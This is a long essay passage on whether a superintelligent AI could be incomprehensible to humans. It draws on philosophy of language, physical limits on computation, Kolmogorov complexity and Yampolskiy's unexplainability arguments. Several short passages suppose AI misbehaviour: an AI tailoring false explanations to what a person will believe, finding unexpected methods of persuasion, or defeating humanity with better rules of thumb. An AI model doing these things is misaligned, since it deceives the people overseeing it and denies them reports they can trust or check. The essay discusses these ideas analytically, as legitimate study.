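Vlerick and Boudry concede that they have only answered McGinn's argument, not shown that humans can understand everything. Their reply also leaves open the possibility that people could have a theory but be able to do little with it. A superintelligence might produce a true theory of consciousness, and technicians might put numbers into its equations and get correct results, like a pupil who can do long division without knowing why it works. Physicists can do far more with quantum theory. They choose which calculation a new problem calls for,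 notice when a result must be wrong, and design devices that nobody has built before. People who could only put numbers into the equations would have a true theory that was still unteachable.

### Did it only happen once?

Chimpanzees can understand more than rats, and humans more than chimpanzees, but this progression may not continue beyond humans. Humans acquired language, which lets them describe things nobody has seen, criticise each other's ideas and pass on the best ones. Perhaps no second step of that size is possible. A more advanced mind might then reach some ideas faster than humans do, without reaching any that humans could never grasp.

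Comparisons between other animals don't help much in judging whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. A dog is cleverer than a fish, but dogs have no theories for a fish to misunderstand. As far as anyone knows, the ability to explain things has appeared on earth only once, and it is hard to extend a trend from a single case. Wolpert points to a longer record, in which evolution has repeatedly added new kinds of mental ability, for example when single cells joined together to form animals, and he expects more such jumps. But his record covers mental abilities of every sort, and only the latest involves science.

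In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that intelligence has "not much further to go" beyond humans, since humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language and culture, with some help from AI, will let people go on learning indefinitely. Still, he does not see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He cites quantum physics, which people still find very hard to understand intuitively a century after its invention. Vlerick and Boudry would say that physicists have used the theory very successfully without that intuition.

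The step from chimpanzees to humans is only weak evidence that there is a similar step above us. The fact that such a step has happened only once is also weak evidence that it could not happen again, because an observer of life on earth before language would have had no example of even the first one.

### A language that nobody could translate

People could still understand plenty about a mind that had an idea they could not grasp. A more extreme possibility is a mind that people could not interpret at all, because everything it thought was foreign to them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the notion of such a mind makes no sense.

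Davidson argued against the popular notion that different cultures or species might have different "conceptual schemes", or ways of dividing up the world. He identified schemes with languages. Two languages share a scheme if people can translate one into the other, so a completely different scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains.

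Explorers who came across creatures that make clicking noises could never have evidence both that the clicks were a language and that nobody could translate any of them. The explorers might notice that the creatures make one click when it starts to rain and another when they want help lifting a log. That would be good evidence of a language, but it would also be the start of a translation. If the explorers tried everything and could not connect a single click with anything the creatures believed or wanted, they would have no reason to call the clicks a language rather than a noise like that of a cooling engine.

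Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, questioned what it would mean for the clicks to be a language if nobody could ever tell that they were. Presumably the creatures would have many true sentences that we could not translate. But he thought that we understand what makes a foreign sentence true only by translating it. To say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white is already to translate it. He also thought it didn't help to say that the creatures' language "organises" the world differently. A person can organise a cupboard only if it has things in it, such as shirts and shoes, and creatures with words for sorting shirts and shoes would have a language rather like ours.

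Davidson also denied that partial failures of translation could make sense of the idea of different conceptual schemes (*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, 2011). To interpret anyone, a listener has to assume that the speaker is right about most everyday things. Suppose a friend sees a sailing boat and calls it by the name of another type of boat. He may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word differently from other people. The listener has to decide which is more likely from everything else the friend says, and often either answer would do. Davidson concluded that when translation breaks down, nothing firmly shows that the speaker has different concepts rather than different beliefs.

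### People who stay nine for ever

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which McGinn cites as an argument that there could be properties we can never grasp. Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine. They could talk, argue and know a great deal about the world, but none of them could ever understand general relativity or James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. If everyone were like this, a philosopher among them might use Davidson's reasoning to argue that they could make no sense of truths beyond their understanding. He would be wrong, because Maxwell's equations would be true even if nobody could understand them. Nagel thought we might be making the same mistake.

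The example is a good argument against the view that people can think about everything that exists, but it does less to show that a wholly uninterpretable mind is possible. These people would understand most of what an ordinary adult said, and they would know when she was hungry or worried about the roof. They would be lost when she talked about electromagnetic fields, but they would have good reason to think she still meant something, because the rest of what she said made sense and her radio worked.

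Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds is a stronger objection to Davidson's view of partial failure. It would be odd to say that they merely disagree with the adult about electromagnetic fields, since they have no beliefs on the subject. They lack a concept that she has, and she could say exactly which one. Davidson might answer that only she could say so. That is true, but the nine-year-olds would lack the concept even if she had never been there.

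### Interpreting part of a superintelligence

Davidson's argument implies that people can discover that a machine is extraordinarily capable only if they know some of the goals it is achieving, even if these are only the tasks in a test they set it. They can then treat the machine as an agent with aims and predict some of what it will do. A machine that nobody could interpret at all might be as powerful as a hurricane, but people would have no grounds for calling it intelligent.

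The realistic case is a superintelligence that people can partly interpret. Conitzer illustrates something like this by imagining humans who serve the interests of ants. He uses ants because no human could give an example of an option that humans could never have thought of. In one scenario, the humans find a way to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many of the ants. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters on the ants' behalf, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms to have more to kill. The ants could not understand this even after it had happened.

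An ant able to interpret those humans might correctly conclude that they wanted to kill anteaters, but it would have no idea about the farms. People could be in a similar position with an AI if they understood its everyday aims and requests but lacked the concepts for some of what it might do.

Ants are an extreme comparison, however, because they have no language and cannot ask what the fences are for. Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better guide. A nine-year-old who hears that a vaccine gives her body practice at fighting a germ can work out why she needs the injection before she catches the disease, even though the explanation leaves out nearly all of immunology. A superintelligence might often be able to explain its plans to people in this way. They would partly understand some of the plans, and could answer some new questions about them but not others.

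Humans might not notice where their understanding of an AI's ideas ran out. As Davidson said, interpreters have to assume that a speaker mostly shares their view of the world, so they tend to translate a strange idea into the nearest familiar one. A child who hears that a magnet has a field may picture grass, but she will soon learn her mistake because adults can tell that she has misunderstood. If every human misunderstood an AI's ideas in the same way, only the AI could correct the mistake.

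### Bats, and what it is like to be one

People sometimes call another mind incomprehensible because they cannot imagine being it. Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* is about this. Bats find their way in the dark by squeaking and listening for echoes, and people have no sense quite like it. McGinn thinks nobody can form the concept of a kind of experience they have never had. If so, someone blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what an echo is like for a bat.

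A biologist can easily understand what a bat is doing without knowing what it is like to be one. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second has come from something about 1.7 metres away. By recording the bat's squeaks, she can work out what it has detected, see that it is chasing a moth, and predict which way it will turn. She may have the opposite problem with a mathematician, whose headaches are much like hers but whose proof she cannot follow.

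Nobody knows whether an AI could have experiences. If one did, its experiences might be even stranger to us than a bat's, but that alone would not make its plans hard to teach to us. Conitzer considers the reverse case, an AI that surpasses people intellectually in every respect but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Such an AI might still be very good at working out what people believe and want.

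McGinn uses the bat to argue against the view that a rational mind can extend its understanding to every concept. He stresses that the obstacle is not complexity, since the bat's experience may be as simple as seeing a colour. Deutsch could reply that he claimed only that people can understand every explanation, and that the feel of an echo does not explain anything. McGinn would answer that a full theory of consciousness has to explain the bat's experience, and that nobody could understand the theory without knowing what the experience is like.

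That may ask too much of a theory. A scientist blind from birth can learn how the three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the human eye respond to light, and then predict which mixtures of coloured light will look identical to sighted people. She can explain a good deal about colour vision that most sighted people cannot.

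## Would an incomprehensible intelligence have to break the laws of physics?

A bat has experiences that people cannot imagine, but it obeys the same laws of physics as everything else. An AI could likewise be incomprehensible in almost every sense without breaking those laws.

A chess program whose moves nobody can foresee in practice still runs on an ordinary computer chip, and a person with its code and enough time could work out its next move. A hobbyist could make the program unpredictable even in principle by having it choose between equally good moves by counting the clicks of a Geiger counter near a radioactive rock. According to standard quantum theory, no calculation can reveal when the next atom will decay.

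The other senses of "incomprehensible" don't require breaking the laws of physics either. A neural network is opaque even though it only does arithmetic. The 500-move chess wins that baffle grandmasters follow from rules a child can learn. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, but it is only a set of marks that people in ancient Crete scratched into clay. And if humans cannot form some concept, the reason lies in their brains, which are physical objects too.

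The exception would be a mind that no universal machine (a computer that can run any other computer's programs) could imitate, even with unlimited time and memory. Such a mind would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, a widely held claim about nature. The program with the radioactive rock doesn't qualify, because a universal machine could calculate the probability of each of its moves.

### A computer that finishes an endless task

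The original Church–Turing thesis is about what a person could calculate by following definite steps. The versions about physics came later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains. The physical thesis is that no physical system can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. It could be false even if the original is true, since a physical process might compute something that a person following definite steps could not. Deutsch, quoted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), holds that what computers can do is "determined by the laws of physics alone, and not by pure mathematics".

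Each theory of physics has its own version of the thesis, according to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026). Some versions could be true and others false. A computer made of idealised billiard balls and a quantum computer can both compute exactly what a Turing machine can, although the quantum computer may be much faster at some tasks.

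A machine that broke the thesis would be a hypercomputer. Suppose one ran Antihydra, the six-rule program that nobody has been able to prove will run for ever. The first step takes half a minute, the second a quarter of a minute, the third an eighth, and so on, so the machine has time for infinitely many steps in one minute. If it rings a bell when Antihydra halts, and the bell hasn't rung after a minute, then Antihydra never halts. Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

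General relativity seems to allow something similar. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, including those for certain rotating, electrically charged black holes, a computer could follow a path that gives it endless time to run, while an observer who ages only a little receives its signals. The observer could then learn whether the computer's program ever halts.

Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. Their simplest case involves an accelerating observer and no black hole. She ages less than a computer that coasts between the same starting point and meeting place, so from her point of view the computer has run faster. The harder she accelerates, the greater the speed-up. But acceleration also makes empty space seem hot to her, and at some temperature she burns up. This limits the speed-up, though the limit is very high. For an observer who could stand only room temperature,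 the speed-up could in theory double more than a hundred trillion times for each second she experienced, but it would still be finite, and so would the number of steps the computer completed.

*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) points out that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically possible, and *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* concludes that they are impossible in the actual world. Some questions can't be settled by any program, but that isn't evidence that nature does more than compute. The machine Antihydra gets each new number by multiplying the last one by one and a half. Mathematicians don't know whether it will ever halt, but it can keep running without an answer to that question.

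Even a hypercomputer would be comprehensible in some ways. Its design takes a paragraph to explain, and anyone can understand the answer "it never halts". But whatever consistent list of axioms mathematicians adopt, some programs run for ever without there being any proof of it from those axioms. For such a program, the hypercomputer might be unable to justify its answer except by reporting that it had checked.

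### Knowing the laws without knowing the mind

An AI on ordinary chips is not a hypercomputer, so a universal machine running the right laws of physics would eventually produce it, along with everything else. This again raises the question from 2011 of how any result of those laws could be incomprehensible if people could write the laws down.

The person who asked this question was responding to Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates our whole universe from beginning to end, and guesses that it might need only about 500 bits, as much information as about 60 characters of text. A program that produced just the Earth would have to be far longer, because it would also have to specify where the Earth was in the output.

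For example, a program of a few lines could print every possible 300-page book. The output would include an accurate history of next year. But to identify that book, you would have to give its position in the list, and that number would be about as long as the book. Having the program therefore wouldn't help anyone learn what will happen next year.

Yudkowsky's figure is so large because his program produces every branch of quantum history, on the view that all possible outcomes of each quantum event really happen. Picking out this Earth therefore means recording how a vast number of those events turned out. Picking out the right star would take only about 80 bits, since astronomers think there are at most about 10²⁴ stars in the part of the universe we can see. People who think that only one outcome happens have the same problem, because they would have to put the outcomes into the program.

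Someone who found the region of the output that contained the superhuman AI would have a list of particles and their positions. To learn what the AI was thinking, they would also need to know which physical states stood for which symbols. Engineers choose this code when they design a laptop, but observers have to infer it for a brain or an alien machine without a manual. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), Wolpert and Korbel show that many physical systems count as carrying out infinitely many computations, depending on the code an observer chooses.

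With the right code, she could read the AI's calculations one by one. But like Susan with her simulation, she might still not understand the outcome. She would already know from the laws of physics what kinds of steps to expect, but those laws apply equally to an AI and a thunderstorm.

### How far above the brain could a computer go?

Physics limits how much a computer can do with a given supply of energy. To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the cell no longer shows which it held. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that the lost information must end up in the surroundings as heat, at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature.

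The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, that much power can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared this limit with estimates of how much computing it would take to do what a brain does. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

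| | Per second |
|---|---|
| Operations probably sufficient to match a brain | 10¹⁵ |
| 8-bit multiplications on 20 watts at Landauer's limit, with current circuit designs | 10¹⁹ |
| Bits erased on 20 watts at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Operations by one kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The number of bits erased per operation varies, so dividing the third figure by the first, which gives seven million, doesn't show how many times better than a brain a machine could be. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers the way current chips do it erases about 500 bits, which lowers the ratio to roughly ten thousand. But a computer that kept enough information to run its steps backwards could in theory erase hardly anything, and Landauer's limit would barely restrict it. Carlsmith compares the calculation to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old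 one, which may have been built of steel.

Engineers also disagree about how close the brain comes to the limits that matter in practice. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, and that a signal uses energy along every stretch of wire. Counting this energy puts the brain much closer to the best possible efficiency. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes his analysis. Even if Cannell is right, he has shown only that a machine could not do much better on the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts has a million times as much power, and it can be much larger than a brain.

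The last row of the table comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In quantum mechanics, the less energy a system has, the longer it takes to change from one distinguishable state to another. Lloyd applied this result to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that used all its energy for computing, including the energy in its mass, which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by the formula *E* = *mc*². The laptop could perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. Its temperature would be around a billion degrees, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd stressed that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach such limits.

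These are limits on speed and memory, not on intelligence. Lloyd's laptop could use all its speed and memory just to count upwards, which takes no intelligence. Nobody knows how to calculate intelligence from operations per second, so the limits don't show how intelligent a machine could be. But they do make it hard to argue that the brain is already as powerful as the laws of physics permit.

They also show how far "in practice" could fall short of "in principle" without any new physics. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 10⁴³ years to repeat one second of the laptop's work. Gwern makes a similar point about an ant in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. With billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. It is unclear how the ant would know how to use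 them.

### Superman and superintelligence

Steven Pinker thinks superintelligence is a comic-book idea. In 2022 he compared it to "superpower", meaning Superman's abilities, such as flight, X-ray vision and heat vision. Anyone can imagine a being with all of these and would recognise one on sight, but Pinker wrote that nobody will ever meet Superman because "he's defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things work". Real machines that fly and real machines that detect X-rays use different technologies, with no single superpower behind them all, and he expected the same of intelligent machines.

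Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied that Pinker was conflating whether superintelligence is a coherent idea with whether physics allows it. A perpetual-motion machine is a coherent idea, since we would know one if we saw it, but physics rules it out. To test whether physics also rules out superintelligence, Aaronson suggested considering a being whose understanding exceeds that of the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He could see no law of nature against it. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry around and run on very little energy. It also did not evolve to do algebraic number theory, so it would be surprising if it had come anywhere near the limit physics sets on intelligence.

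He added that people today have superpowers by the standards of a few centuries ago. They can video call any of several billion others on a handheld screen.

Pinker's comparison works well against the machine gods of fiction, some of which know things without having any way to find them out, but less well against Aaronson's test, which requires only more of something that already exists. In his response, Pinker shifted his argument from physics to engineering and money. He pointed out that nobody had built the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted decades ago, although they are physically possible, because they would be very difficult to make and not much use. His expectation that each ability would need its own technology also looks less plausible now that one AI model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

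A being that passed Aaronson's test could still be comprehensible. Most people could not follow von Neumann's mathematics, but they could understand his jokes, and students now learn much of that mathematics.

### The air conditioner

Some machines look like magic to people who lack the relevant science. Yudkowsky uses the example of cooling a house to explain what he calls a strongly uncontainable agent, which has strategies that others would not expect to work even if told exactly what the strategies were.

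A clever builder a thousand years ago could have suggested running cold river water through the rooms to cool a house, but he would never have suggested an air conditioner. If someone had given him a perfect drawing of one, he would have seen a sealed loop of pipe, a pump and some fans, with nothing cold going in, and he might reasonably have guessed that it would heat the house.

It works because a liquid takes in heat when it evaporates. The loop contains a liquid that evaporates easily, and when it evaporates indoors, it takes heat from the room. The pump then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside, so it gives off its heat there and turns back into liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve, where its pressure and temperature drop, and returns indoors.

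The builder could learn this. He already knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind, which is the same effect. He would need to see for himself that squeezing a gas heats it, and to learn something about electricity to understand the motor. His brain is as good as ours, and he lacks only facts. The air conditioner is beyond him until somebody explains it, but it breaks no laws of physics.

How often a superintelligence might surprise people in this way depends on how well they know the subject. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the nuclei, so we can be confident that no AI will find a chemical recipe for turning lead into gold. We know much less about what makes people change their minds, so an AI might find methods of persuasion that nobody would have expected to work.

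*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expects few such surprises. In its example, a superintelligence asked how to make more paperclips would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their raw materials. This advice would be better than a management consultant's, but of the same kind. That may well be true of paperclips, but a tenth-century builder could have reasoned the same way about cooling and predicted thicker walls and more river water, not air conditioning.

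The laws an AI has to obey are also not quite the same as the laws people have written down. Around 1900, physicists found that radium gave off heat year after year with no visible fuel, and some wondered whether it broke conservation of energy. The energy came from the atomic nucleus, which nobody had discovered yet. A machine that seemed to break a law of physics might similarly show that people had missed something.

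It is harder to say whether there could be a device that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen it work. A chimpanzee can learn that pressing a button makes a room cooler, but no teacher could make it understand why. Humans might be in the same position with some future machine. We could then "understand" the machine only by simulating, with pencil and paper, a mind that does understand it, as in the Chinese room.

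Nobody knows whether such devices are possible. Engineers can explain every machine that humans have designed, which is some evidence that they could explain other machines too, but human designs are hardly a fair sample. With an alien device, people could measure the energy going in and out, take it apart and test the pieces. They might still fail to see why the whole thing worked, because the explanation was too long or used a concept they could not form, and no law of physics rules out either possibility.

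### What no mind could do

In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future from them. No real AI could do this, however well it reasoned.

One obstacle is chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball moving without friction between three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. If two possible paths for the ball are an atom's width apart when they reach a disc, its curve sends them off at slightly different angles. By the next disc they are at least five times as far apart, and the gap grows at least fivefold again with every bounce.

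| Bounces | Distance between the two paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres (one atom) |
| 6 | 1.6 micrometres (smaller than most bacteria) |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres (more than a disc's radius) |

After twelve bounces, one path could lead straight to the centre of a disc while the other missed it. More intelligence doesn't help, because the geometry is already easy. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. Below the size of an atom, quantum mechanics limits the prediction, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

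Heninger concludes that a superintelligence would hardly be better than a person at keeping the ball among the discs. Good players don't try to keep it there, and instead catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps where they know what it will do.

This is stronger evidence of limits on prediction than of limits on what an AI could achieve. A thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without forecasting the weather. An AI that could nudge the ball after each bounce would not need to predict the twelfth bounce, and in a chaotic system a very small nudge is enough. Gwern cites the mathematician von Neumann's plan to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. To control the ball, however, the AI would have to keep watching it and be able to touch it.

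Even in systems that aren't chaotic, an AI needs data. In his first debate with Aaronson, Pinker argued that making scientists think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because somebody still has to build the particle accelerators and run the clinical trials. Faster thinking would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. A cleverer scientist might design a better trial, or find the answer in existing data, but could not deduce from first principles which patients missed their doses.

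The speed of light limits how well a large mind could coordinate its thoughts. A signal takes at least three minutes to get from Earth to Mars. Even in Lloyd's one-litre laptop, each bit could change about ten billion times before light got from one side to the other, so the parts would mostly have to work separately.

Even that laptop would take too long to solve some problems by trying every possibility. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes to choose from. At 5 × 10⁵⁰ routes a second, the laptop would need about four billion trillion years to check them all. Computer scientists have faster methods, but every known method that always finds the best route takes, in the worst case, a time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

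Gwern argues that AI could still be much better than humans at problems like this, because an agent rarely needs a method that always works perfectly. Researchers have found the best route through one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05% of the best possible. An agent can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor so that their robots don't need good vision. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

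Finally, if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, no physical mind could work out what every program will do. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, in which a civilisation spreads across countless galaxies and pools everything it learns. The program's creator then sends the civilisation another 400-bit program and asks whether that program will ever halt. The civilisation might not know, because there are far more programs of that length than it could ever study, and some of them may contain civilisations just as large.

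## Must a very capable mind be too complex to explain?

A short description doesn't guarantee understanding. A 400-bit program fits on one line of text, yet people may never learn whether it halts. A description might also be too long for people to understand, because they have limited time to read. If a very capable mind could not have a short description, perhaps no explanation of it would be short enough for a person to grasp. Part of this argument can be made exact, because mathematicians can measure complexity.

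### The shortest program

Suppose two files each contain a million binary digits. The first repeats "01" throughout, and the second records a million coin tosses. A short program can print the first file by repeating "01" half a million times. A program that prints the second will almost certainly have to contain the whole list of tosses, so it will be about a million digits long.

So the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a file, is tiny for the first file and about a million bits for the second. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, however long the file is.

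Most files, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different files of a million binary digits but far fewer programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one file in a thousand has such a program.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand. A telephone directory has high complexity but is easy to understand. Antihydra, a Turing machine with only six states, has low complexity, yet nobody has proved that it runs for ever.

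### A sequence that defeats its predictor

An agent needs to make predictions to work out which actions will bring it closer to its goals. Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author on the definition of intelligence, looked for a simple program that could learn to predict almost anything. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he proved that no such program exists.

In Legg's set-up, a program reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct. The program has unlimited time and memory, and it only has to learn sequences that some program could generate. Legg showed that a program able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n*.

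For each predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses, so the predictor is always wrong. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The first digit is therefore 1. The predictor guesses 1 next, so the second digit is 0, and so on, which gives 101010….

This works on any predictor. The program that generates the contrary sequence is the predictor plus an instruction to reverse each guess, so it is hardly longer than the predictor itself. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor can learn all sequences of complexity up to a million, its contrary sequence must be more complex than that, so the predictor must have a complexity of about a million or more. Adding randomness to the guesses doesn't help, because the contrary program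 can always output the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

Legg also found a limit on what people can prove about powerful predictors. Whatever consistent axioms mathematicians use, there is a level of complexity beyond which they cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the predictor in it. That predictor would then have a short description, which the first result rules out. Legg put this level at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

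### What a simple program can learn

Legg's theorem is about programs that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A very simple program can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0, for example, will learn a sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever.

Legg even described a single short program that learns to predict every sequence whose digits don't take too long to calculate. After seeing 20 digits, it runs every program of up to 20 bits for about two million steps each. It discards those whose output doesn't match the digits so far, then predicts the digit that the first remaining program outputs next. With each new digit, it tries longer programs and runs them for twice as long. It can fail only on sequences that take an astronomical time to generate, such as one that takes 10³⁰ steps to reach its hundredth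 digit. It is hard to think of anything in nature that would produce such a sequence. An AI could fail to predict all of these sequences and still outperform people at everything they care about.

This short program is too slow to be useful, because the computation it needs roughly quadruples with every digit. Legg's theorem still holds if running time counts towards complexity, since reversing a guess takes almost no time. A very general predictor can therefore be short only if it is slow. A fast one might need to store a lot of knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show how much an AI would need for the tasks it actually faces.

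A simple learning program can acquire a large store of knowledge from data. The code for training a small language model can fit in a few hundred lines, and a large model trained in much the same way contains billions of numbers. Most of the complexity in those numbers comes from the training data. It could therefore be easy to explain how a system learns and very hard to explain what it has learned.

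Even a complex program may be comprehensible. A million bits is about as much information as a novella contains, and programmers manage much longer programs by dividing them into parts they can understand separately.

### Explanations that leave nothing out

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI must be incomprehensible, in the sense that for some of its decisions, no human could "completely understand" any perfectly accurate explanation.

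He reasons that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the AI's whole program but keep everything relevant to the decision. That is like compressing a file without losing any of it, which is impossible for some files. The AI would have to either simplify its explanation, making it less accurate, or provide what amounts to a copy of itself.

Files like the coin tosses exist, but that does not show that an AI's decisions are like them. An explanation of one decision also does not have to reproduce the whole program. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that considers a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant but mentions only the two most important when it explains its decision. He objects that this explanation is inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed.

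Whether the 98 minor facts matter depends on the case. Suppose the AI adds up points and lends to anyone who scores at least 50, and the minor facts together can never add more than 10 points.

| | Two main facts | Other 98 facts | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 20 | 4 | 24 | Refused |
| Second applicant | 45 | 3 | 48 | Refused |

The first applicant can have an explanation that is both short and exactly right, because with 20 points from the two main facts she would have been refused whatever the others were. If the second applicant heard only about the main facts, she would not learn that two more points from the minor ones would have got her the loan. In a neural network, the facts can affect one another in complicated ways, so it is harder to prove that the minor ones make no difference.

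Yampolskiy adds that an AI could make only decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. This would make some of its decisions worse, though how much worse would vary from task to task.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He claims that people can never fully understand a mind with many more possible states than their own. But a mileage counter with enough wheels has more possible states than a human brain, and a child can understand how it works. He also compares explanations to mathematical proofs, and points out that some true statements have no proof. But if a program refused a particular loan, a record of the program's steps always proves that it did.

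### A program that contradicts its examiner

Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem that Charlesworth (2014) explains for AI researchers in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. The theorem concerns an agent (a person, a team or a machine) studying software that judges whether other programs ever halt. Roughly, if the agent can prove for every program whether the software would judge it wrongly, the agent can also settle a case that the software cannot.

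The proof uses a trick like Legg's. Charlesworth describes a program called CheckMate that runs the software to get a verdict on CheckMate itself, and then does the opposite:

- If the verdict is that CheckMate halts, it runs for ever.
- If the verdict is that CheckMate never halts, it halts.
- If the software never reaches a verdict, CheckMate waits for ever, so it never halts.

Any verdict the software gives on CheckMate is wrong. The agent can do better than the software if it can prove whether the software makes a mistake about CheckMate. If the agent proves that there is no mistake, it can conclude that the software never answers and CheckMate never halts. If the agent proves that there is a mistake, it knows that the opposite verdict is right.

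Suppose a superintelligence could settle every such case that people can. People could not then have this complete knowledge of it, because that knowledge would let them settle a case that it couldn't. The same is true of a program that perfectly simulated human thought. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, concludes that either human thinking is not computation or people have a "blind spot" about it. Unlike earlier attempts to apply Kurt Gödel's theorems to the mind, his argument doesn't depend on people never making mistakes.

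The blind spot could be very small, since failing to prove just one fact about the software is enough. Charlesworth's first version of the theorem used the word "understand", but in 2014 he replaced it with "deduce" to be clearer. A conclusion about understanding requires a further assumption, that fully understanding a thing requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He bases this on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. The 2014 paper takes no position on whether the assumption is true.

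A woman who doesn't know how her brain works can still explain why she took an umbrella. This is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's inference that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself.

### Who understands a jet engine?

Engineers know that a jet engine compresses air and burns fuel in it, and that the hot gas rushes out of the back, turning a turbine that drives the compressor on its way. They can use this to work out what will happen if a bird damages a blade, or to design a new engine. But a perfectly accurate explanation would have to describe every swirl of burning gas, which no engineer could take in, so by Yampolskiy's standard nobody comprehends jet engines. Nobody could completely explain a friend's choice of lunch either, since that would mean describing the activity of billions of brain cells.

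Yampolskiy accepts that his result applies widely, including to science and social life. This breadth makes it less alarming than the word "incomprehensible" suggests. If people fail to comprehend superhuman AI only in the way they fail to comprehend their friends, they may still understand it quite well.

He also says there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it, which is sometimes true. Engineers can ignore individual molecules because their effects average out, and they can test this by running the engine. The details missing from an explanation of an AI may not average out. An explanation might be right about 999 out of 1,000 loan decisions but leave out a strange rule that decides the remaining one. People who relied on the explanation would not know which applicant it was wrong about.

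An AI might also choose what to leave out of an explanation. Yampolskiy warns that it could tailor false explanations to what a particular person would believe. A simplified explanation is much safer if people can check it independently.

### Processes without a shortcut

You can work out what day of the week it will be in a million days without counting through them. A million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one, so it will be the same day of the week as tomorrow. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, thinks many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

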